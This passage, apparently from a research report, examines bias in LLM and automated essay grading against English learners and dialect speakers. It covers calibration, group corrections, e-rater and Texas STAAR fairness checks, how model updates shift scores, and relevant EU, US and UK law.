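| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| Average | 1.19 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 0.67 |

On average, the rewritten answers removed a little under half of the added difference and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Copies and paraphrases did not help on average, probably because they repeated what the model had already seen. However, results varied a lot between training runs, and Wang and colleagues identify statistically significant improvements only on questions 1 and 5.

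The column for real answers is the best test of the explanation. Including 20 more strong answers by English learners removed only about a quarter of the added difference on average, and none on question 4. They should have helped much more if a shortage of such answers caused the whole problem. The shortage is probably part of the cause, but either 20 answers are too few or something else contributes.

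The method also risks teaching BERT to give full marks to incomplete answers in learner English, because each rewritten answer automatically received the top score, even if GPT-4o had left out a piece of evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only short science answers, and that content and style may not be separable when language is part of what is being assessed.

*Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (Fan and Yun, 2026) tested two other remedies on a similar model, DeBERTa. Among essays with high human scores, the model underrated English learners relative to native speakers by 0.103 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about half a point on a six-point scale. Counting each learner's essay about 6.5 times in training reduced the gap only to 0.094. Training the model to treat essays with nearly equal human scores as similar, whichever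 group wrote them, reduced it to 0.062.

This suggests that giving English learners more weight isn't enough if the model still associates their English with low scores. But the evidence is weak, because about two thirds of the learners' essays came from a separate collection with its own rubric. Essays with the same high score may differ in quality between the two collections, so part of the gap may not be bias.

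### Calibrating a grader to human scores

A school that prompts a commercial model usually can't change the model's training data, but it can calibrate the scores against human marks on a sample of essays.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* recommends this approach after comparing five models with human raters on nearly 40,000 essays. The essays came from ASAP 2.0, which has one overall score per essay, and from ELLIPSE and DREsS, two collections of learners' essays with separate scores for each trait. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was much harsher on some traits than others. When the prompt listed only the names of the traits, its scores on ELLIPSE's five-point scale averaged 1.04 points below human scores for grammar but 0.12 points below for cohesion.

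Five essays were enough to detect the large offset in grammar scores. For overall scores on ASAP 2.0 with a full rubric, the offset was only 0.05 points, and detecting it took 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other.

Measuring an offset accurately takes more essays than detecting it. The published figures imply that the errors in the model's grammar scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a correction based on five essays could easily be wrong by half a point. Estimating the correction to within 0.1 points would take about 150 essays.

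A correction also applies only to the model and prompt it was calculated for. With a shorter prompt, the same model's offset on ASAP 2.0 was −0.39 instead of −0.05. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 models on essays from ENEM, a Brazilian national exam marked from 0 to 1,000, and found that their severity differed by up to 219 points. Yet their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school that looked only at correlations wouldn't notice that switching models could change everybody's marks.

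Calibration can make a grader look much better without making it fairer. Adding 1.04 points to each of Llama's grammar scores would raise its QWK from 0.20 to about 0.49, ignoring the limits of the scale. It wouldn't change the gap between any two groups. Suppose a model scores essays by equal numbers of Standard English speakers and AAVE speakers, and the essays are equally good:

| | Standard English speakers | AAVE speakers | Gap |
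|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Model average | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Model average after adding 0.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

The model's overall average was 3.2, so adding 0.8 to every score raises it to the human average of 4.0. This corrects the severity but leaves the gap between the groups unchanged: (3.4 + 0.8) − (3.0 + 0.8) = 0.4. If the pass mark is 4, a typical writer from either group fails before the correction, and only the typical Standard English speaker passes after it.

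Correcting score compression can widen the gap in points. If the model has shrunk the spread of scores by a third, the school has to multiply each score's distance from the average by 1.5 to restore it, which turns a gap of 0.4 points into 0.6.

### Different corrections for different groups

The school could remove the gap by adding 0.6 to the Standard English speakers' scores and 1.0 to the AAVE speakers' scores. It would need to know each student's group, have enough human scores from each group, and trust those scores.

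The number of human-marked essays needed quickly becomes impractical. In the ASAP 2.0 results, the errors in Llama's overall scores had a standard deviation of about 0.86 points. At that level of error, measuring the difference between two groups' offsets to within 0.1 points takes nearly 600 human-marked essays from each group, and covering Gayed's 11 first languages would take over 6,000. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) notes that small samples can prevent testers from checking fairness for some groups at all, and mentions statistical methods that improve estimates for small groups. Such methods typically pull an uncertain estimate towards the average for all groups, which reduces random error but can also hide a bias that affects only one small group.

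The school would also have to show that the offset is bias, which Gayed makes a condition for removing it by calibration. If German speakers' higher scores partly reflect better essays, a correction would take away marks they had earned.

The main objection to a group correction is that it depends on who the writer is, so identical essays by students from different groups would get different marks. An AAVE speaker who wrote in Standard English would receive the extra 0.4 points without having lost any for dialect. A white student from the South who wrote "They is not the same" might lose marks for it and receive no correction.

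Correcting scores by a group average fixes the average but leaves many individual scores wrong. Supporters of the correction can fairly reply that leaving a known bias in place also treats equal work unequally. It would be better to stop the grader from penalising wording such as "They is not the same" than to correct its scores afterwards.

Moving the cutoffs between grades doesn't avoid the problem. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) suggests adjusted cutoffs as one possible way to mitigate bias, after finding larger group differences than expected. For example, a program might round a model score of 3.45 down to 3, while a lower cutoff would make it a 4. Using the same cutoffs for everybody can correct for a model that is too harsh or lenient overall, but two students with equally good essays could still get different grades if the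 model scores them differently. Using different cutoffs for each group is another way of correcting scores by group.

### Separate scores for content and language

A history teacher can score content and language separately and count only the content score. This avoids penalizing a missing "a" or "the" twice, as long as the content score doesn't depend on language.

Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, show how hard that is to establish. They used 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English, with reference scores from 12 human raters. GPT-4.1 scored each essay for overall quality and, in separate prompts, for ten individual qualities. The table shows how well its scores correlated with the human scores for two of those qualities.

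| Human score | GPT-4.1 scoring that quality | GPT-4.1 scoring overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of language | 0.848 | 0.927 |
| Logic | 0.810 | 0.921 |

GPT-4.1's scores for overall quality predicted the human scores for logic better than its scores for logic did. One explanation is a halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay influences the scores for individual qualities. But the human scores for logic and overall quality also had a correlation of 0.982. The best writers may have had the best arguments, or the human raters may have shown a halo effect too. Either way, a "content" score could match these raters closely while mostly measuring general command of English.

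There is also some evidence that models can partly separate one quality of an essay from another. Bannò and colleagues tested whether graders could identify which qualities were unusually weak or strong in an essay compared with its others. GPT-4.1 scored 45 on their measure for identifying weak logic, compared with 24 for a single human rater and about 12 for guessing. It did worse than the human rater at identifying strong logic (21 compared with 33).

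Asking for each score in a separate prompt may help. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), which tested graduate students' academic English, reports particularly good results with this method. It stops one score from influencing the next, but the model still reads the same non-standard sentences each time. In Huang and Wilson's study, GPT-4o's errors differed for English learners even when it scored the development of ideas.

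A narrower definition of content may be more reliable. PyrEval, which Kim and colleagues tested, looks for specific scientific ideas and rarely missed one because of grammar. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that spelling errors had little effect on an LLM-based scorer until more than 30% of characters were wrong, which is one or two letters in a five-letter word. Dialect is different from misspelling, however, and a scorer unaffected by spelling errors could still be affected by a phrase like "She be telling people".

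A checklist of ideas can miss a good point that its designers didn't anticipate. Students also learn less about their writing if the language score is dropped, but adding it back restores part of the penalty. A student with 5 out of 6 for content and 3 out of 6 for language gets 4.0 if the two scores count equally and 4.6 if language counts for 20%. The school has to choose the weights according to what it wants to measure.

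### Broader rubrics and sample answers

A rubric can accept several argument structures by asking for a clear claim anywhere in the essay. None of the studies in this section tested such a rubric, but there is evidence that a rubric's wording can shift scores unexpectedly. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, replacing the trait names with full descriptions made Llama 3.1 70B harsher on cohesion in ELLIPSE (from −0.12 to −0.55) and on organisation in DREsS (from −0.24 to −0.40). A rubric that explains three acceptable structures at length could therefore make a grader stricter, so a school should test it on real essays first.

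A broader rubric may also make human raters less consistent. Eighty people from varied backgrounds rated the essays that Bannò and colleagues used, judging English as a means of communication between non-native speakers instead of by native-speaker norms. Their agreement was low, at 0.30 for overall quality and 0.24 for logic on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study did not compare this rubric with a conventional one, so the low agreement may have other causes, such as some raters being stricter than others.

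Bannò and colleagues kept only the 12 raters whose scores fitted their statistical model for every quality, and agreement on overall quality rose to 0.58. Selecting raters this way is a standard method of getting dependable reference scores, but if some of the other 68 raters valued a different kind of argument, it may have removed the variety that a broader rubric is meant to allow.

Another option is to include sample answers in several varieties of English in the prompt, such as a top answer in Standard English beside equally good ones in Indian and Singaporean English. Wang and colleagues tried something similar when they added strong answers in learner English to the training data. But they used a fine-tuned BERT model, so their results don't show whether a few samples in a prompt would have the same effect.

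The graded samples in the prompt would have to come from speakers of each variety, and teachers would have to confirm that they deserve the same score. The samples should also contain different ideas, because a single Nigerian sample might teach the grader to look for that student's argument rather than to accept Nigerian English. Including samples at every score level for several varieties would make the prompt long. If the only weak samples were in non-standard English, the samples could make the bias worse.

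### Standardising the English before scoring

A school could have one model rewrite every answer in Standard English and another score the result. If the score gap between groups comes only from language, this should close it. But the gap could also close because the rewriting improves the content of the answers.

The closest experiment, reported in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), concerns software that tries to detect AI-written text. It used ChatGPT to rewrite TOEFL essays, with an instruction to make the word choices sound more like a native speaker's, to test whether limited vocabulary explained the detectors' bias against non-native writers. Changing the vocabulary is reasonable when testing a detector, but vocabulary is part of what a TOEFL grader is meant to assess, so scoring the rewritten essays would mean scoring ChatGPT's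 English.

The method makes more sense in mathematics or history, where the main danger is a change in meaning. Even the careful edits by Siedahmed and colleagues reversed the meaning of at least one answer. A model can also add reasoning that the student left out. For example, it might change "The triangle isosceles, so the base angles equal" to "The triangle has two equal sides, so it is isosceles and its base angles are equal," which adds the two equal sides as a justification.

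Rewriting answers in Standard English could raise their scores by removing language bias or by improving the answers themselves. To separate these effects, researchers could also rewrite answers that are already in Standard English. If those answers' scores rise just as much, the rewriting is improving answers in general. If only the answers in other varieties gain, and teachers find the same reasoning in the originals and the rewrites, the grader was probably penalising the language.

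## How graders in use are checked, and what the law requires

An organisation that marks millions of essays can't run a controlled experiment on every question, so it routinely compares its automated scores with human raters' scores. Much of the method for doing this comes from ETS's work on e-rater, its scoring engine for the GRE and the TOEFL. E-rater is much older than LLM graders. It measures features of an essay, such as length, grammar and word choice, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results.

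### Where e-rater and human raters disagreed

In 1999, researchers found that e-rater scored Chinese speakers higher than human raters did, and Arabic and Spanish speakers lower. In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (2012), Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali tested a much newer version on about 6,000 GRE essays. For most groups, e-rater's average was almost identical to the human average, although human raters gave slightly higher scores to African American and American Indian men. For every gender and ethnic group, e-rater's scores on one of the two GRE tasks correlated more closely with a human rater's than two human raters' scores did with each other.

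Mainland China was the exception. *A few more e-rater notes*, a page on the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources, quotes ETS figures in which e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did on one GRE task (a standardized mean difference, or SMD, of 0.60). On the TOEFL, the SMD was 0.25.

People in Taiwan also speak Chinese, but their GRE essays showed no such difference, so first language alone can't be the reason. But e-rater did favour writers from Taiwan on the TOEFL, as The Hechinger Report notes. A fairness result from one test may not apply to another, even when both use the same engine.

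Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, looked for the cause of such differences. Human raters appeared to follow conditional rules, while e-rater weighted all the features and added them up. For example, a rater might give an essay made up mostly of memorised text no more than 3, while e-rater might start at 3, add 1.0 for length and 0.6 for vocabulary, subtract 0.6 for grammar, and arrive at 4.

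The study's results, as Vice reports them, fit this explanation. Essays from mainland China got low marks for grammar and mechanics but above-average marks for length and sophisticated vocabulary, which suggested to the researchers that many students had memorised large chunks of text. Essays by African Americans got low marks for grammar, style and organisation, and human raters often scored them substantially higher.

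E-rater's measure of organisation is closely related to length, and length may affect these scores more than dialect does. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth, the 2018 study found that e-rater penalised language errors less severely than human raters did. If so, heavy penalties for AAVE grammar are probably not the main reason for the lower scores.

Vice also reports that e-rater raised scores for students from China by an average of 1.3 points and lowered African Americans' scores by 0.81. These figures are hard to reconcile with the smaller differences found earlier. GRE essay scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 in other ETS research, so an SMD of 0.60 is only about 0.54 points. The 2012 difference for African American men was slight. The 2018 figures may come from essays chosen because e-rater and the raters disagreed about them. If so, they would overstate the difference for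 a typical student.

### Using the engine only as a check

ETS responded to the subgroup differences by keeping e-rater out of the final GRE score. *Evaluation of the e-rater® Scoring Engine for the GRE® Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) describes the procedure. If the human score and e-rater's score differ by no more than half a point, the human score stands. Otherwise, a second person rates the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. The researchers expected more than 40% of essays to need a second rater, and they found no subgroup differences of concern.

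Keeping e-rater out of the score made the results slightly less consistent. Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005) describe a test on 5,950 people who had taken the writing section twice. A score that combined one human rating with e-rater's was within half a point of the person's score from the other sitting 77.7% of the time, compared with 75.5% when e-rater only checked the human rating.

A biased engine can still have a small effect on scores through the check. Suppose an essay deserves a 4, but the engine gives it a 3. A human rater who is too harsh and also gives it a 3 agrees with the engine, so the low score stands. A rater who gives it a 4 or a 5 triggers a second rating. If raters give a 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, the average final score is:

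0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 3.9

The 4.5 is the average of the first rater's 5 and a typical second rating of 4. With an accurate engine, the average would be 4.0. The check therefore reduces a bias of one point to a tenth of a point.

### The industry's thresholds

Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed guidelines for approving and maintaining scoring engines. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), a technical report on the state's reading and writing tests, credits them with these limits:

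| Comparison | Limit |
|---|---|
| QWK between engine and human scores | At least 0.70 |
| QWK compared with that of two human raters | No more than 0.10 lower |
| SMD between engine and human scores | No more than 0.15 in either direction |

Texas applies the same limit of 0.15 to each group of students. ETS has used a stricter limit of 0.10 for subgroups. The GPT-3.5 grader that scored German speakers 0.29 standard deviations too high exceeds both limits, and so does e-rater for test takers from mainland China on the GRE and the TOEFL.

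A limit of 0.15 still allows a substantial bias. A grader that added 0.15 standard deviations to half the writers' scores and subtracted 0.15 from the rest would pass every check in the table, because neither group's SMD would exceed 0.15. But the two SMDs would differ by 0.30, so an operator should also compare the groups with each other.

### Texas and its English learners

In spring 2024, Texas used an engine from Cambium Assessment to score about 9.7 million written answers from its reading and writing tests. The engine scored about 72% of the answers without human involvement. Texas sent the rest to people. Some of these were chosen at random, and others because they were unusual or because the engine's estimate of its accuracy was low. The human score always replaced the engine's.

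For each question, Cambium trains Texas's engine on human scores, using measures of spelling, grammar, sentence variety and meaning. The engine isn't an LLM grader in this report's sense, because it doesn't follow a rubric in a prompt. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Cambium researchers Kwako and Ormerod (2024) examined a different essay scorer for differences by race, gender and English-learner status. That scorer was built on XLNet, a language model from before ChatGPT, whereas Texas's results concern its own engine.

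Texas publishes those results by student group. The table shows the engine's average score minus the human average, in standard deviations. Texas subtracts the engine's average from the human average, so the signs here are the reverse of those it publishes.

| Group | Short answers (1 point) | Short answers (2 points) | Essay conventions | Essay ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
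| Black | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Latino | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| White | +0.01 | +0.04 | −0.03 | +0.02 |

All of these differences are far below either limit. English learners, whom Texas calls emergent bilingual students, wrote about 66,000 of the essays in the comparison, far more than in the study by Tate and colleagues. The engine's scores were nearly as spread out as the human ones, so score compression is unlikely to hide much of a difference. On one of the eight two-point questions, however, the engine missed the target for exact agreement on English learners' answers.

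This is some of the best evidence that an automated grader can avoid adding to the gap in human scores. It doesn't show whether the human scores were fair. The engine was also trained on some of the essays, so its agreement with human graders may be slightly higher than it would be on new essays.

Texas's rules for unusual answers also matter for fairness. An answer longer than 30 characters and mostly in Spanish gets a zero without a human check. Texas can defend this on a test of English, and it affected only about 0.1% of essays. Answers with many words missing from the engine's training data go to an expert. Nearly all of them get a zero, and the Texas Education Agency says it could consider no longer sending them to people. But about 3% of the 1,868 third-grade essays in this category, or around 56, earned at least a point for ideas. Those children would have lost their points under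 an automatic zero, and children who spell phonetically or write in a dialect might be especially at risk.

Other operators have published less. Vice surveyed the American states and found that 21 used automated essay scoring. In 18 of them, people checked only 5% to 20% of the essays. Vendors disclose little about their algorithms, and Vice describes ETS as one of the few vendors, if not the only one, to have published research on bias in its engine. Among commercial English tests, the TOEFL has combined e-rater's scores with human ones, while the Pearson Test of English has relied on automated scoring alone.

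A teacher who pastes essays into a chatbot usually has none of these safeguards. The teacher has no human scores to compare with the chatbot's, a class is too small to test for group differences, and the model's provider decides when to replace it.

### Twelve LLM graders as raters

*LLM Judges as Raters* shows what such checks can miss when the grader is an LLM. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba each scored 977 Brazilian exam essays three times, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 essays in English. The study is a preprint by a single researcher, who registered the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data and accessed all the models through Amazon's platform.

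On the Brazilian exam's 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 scored essays 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points. The human scores come from websites where students submit practice essays, so their average isn't a perfect standard, but the gap between the models doesn't depend on it. On the four sets of English essays, the average scores of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the averages of two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

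These differences affect who passes. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian exam, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite. Calibration with 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% then passed on Nova Lite's score and failed on the human one.

The author also tested for a halo effect, in which an essay's score for one quality influences its scores for others. In the planned comparison, the effect seemed stronger in the models than in trained raters, but the models and raters had scored different essays. The difference disappeared when the author compared their scores on the same essays, and the author considers the question unresolved. Scoring each quality in a separate request halved the effect for a typical model.

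### Why an update can void a fairness check

The study made five comparisons between an older model and its successor on the Brazilian essays:

| Update | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
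| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

Correlation can't detect a change in severity, and Sonnet's even rose slightly when its scores fell by 133 points. QWK does respond to severity. If two graders have the same spread of scores and a correlation of r, and their averages differ by d standard deviations, then for continuous scores:

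QWK = r / (1 + d²/2)

With a correlation of 0.50, a difference in average score of 0.74 standard deviations (about 133 points on this exam) lowers QWK from 0.50 to 0.39. The author had expected QWK to stay the same after an update, but it clearly changed in four of the five cases. A school that monitored QWK might therefore notice a change, but a lower QWK could also mean that the model's errors had become more random, whereas the average score shows the cause directly.

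A change in a grader's severity can also change the gap between groups' pass rates without any new bias. Suppose the pass mark is 600, the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 100, and the two groups average 800 and 700. About 98% of the first group and 84% of the second pass. If an update takes 133 points off every score, the pass rates fall to about 75% and 37%. The gap between the pass rates grows from 14 percentage points to 38, even though the gap between the average scores is still 100 points.

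An update could also change how a model reacts to dialect, but the essay collections in this study don't include information about the students' backgrounds. The results of a fairness test are therefore evidence only about the model version, prompt and rubric it used. Even rewording the rubric for the English essays considerably changed the order of the models from harshest to most lenient.

Scoring the same 20 essays before and after an update would usually have detected four of the five changes. Detecting whether an update affected two groups differently takes many more essays. If the change in an essay's score typically varies by 75 points, an operator would need about 220 essays from each group for an 80% chance of detecting that an update had moved the groups' scores 20 points (about 0.11 standard deviations) apart.

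An operator may be unable to compare versions of a model, as when Amazon's platform withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the study. Cambium retrains its engine on new answers during the test period, but Texas controls the timing and compares the retrained engine's scores with human scores.

### The law in Europe, the United States and Britain

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, at every level from schools to vocational training. Providers must examine the data used to build and test these systems for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how accurate the systems are, and make it possible for people to oversee them. Schools and exam boards that use such a system must assign trained people to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

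The Act doesn't set a limit for QWK or SMD, so a provider has to justify its own. The Act also requires a new assessment after any change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that may affect whether the system meets the requirements.

The Act has an exemption for some systems that only support human decisions. Its introductory text gives the example of software that checks whether a teacher has departed from an earlier grading pattern. A grader that gives the final mark would not qualify, but one that only checks human scores, as e-rater does for the GRE, might qualify if it doesn't replace or influence human judgment without proper review.

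In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits schools and universities that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. It doesn't mention dialect, so a student who lost marks for writing in AAVE would have to connect the penalty to race. Intentional discrimination is hard to show when the model isn't given the student's race. Federal rules have also covered practices that disadvantage a group without a good educational reason, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue under those rules, and an executive order in April 2025 made enforcing them a low priority for federal agencies.

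The law can still influence an institution's choices. Vice describes a 2012 New Jersey Institute of Technology study of ACCUPLACER, a machine-scored test for placing students in writing classes. The test didn't reliably predict the later writing grades of female, Asian, Hispanic and African American students, and the institute decided that it couldn't defend its use of the test against a civil rights claim. Reliably predicting each group's later grades is a different standard from agreement with human raters, and a grader could meet one standard and not the other. Outside researchers can rarely test either, because federal law prohibits the release of students' scores without their consent.

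Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, said in 2024 that using AI as the only marker of a student's work would not comply with its rules. Exam boards can still use AI to check human marking. The Equality Act 2010 also prohibits schools, universities and exam boards in Britain from using a practice that puts people of a particular race or national origin at a disadvantage, unless the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. An exam board could probably defend a penalty for non-standard grammar in an English language exam, but the same penalty would be much harder to defend in mathematics.
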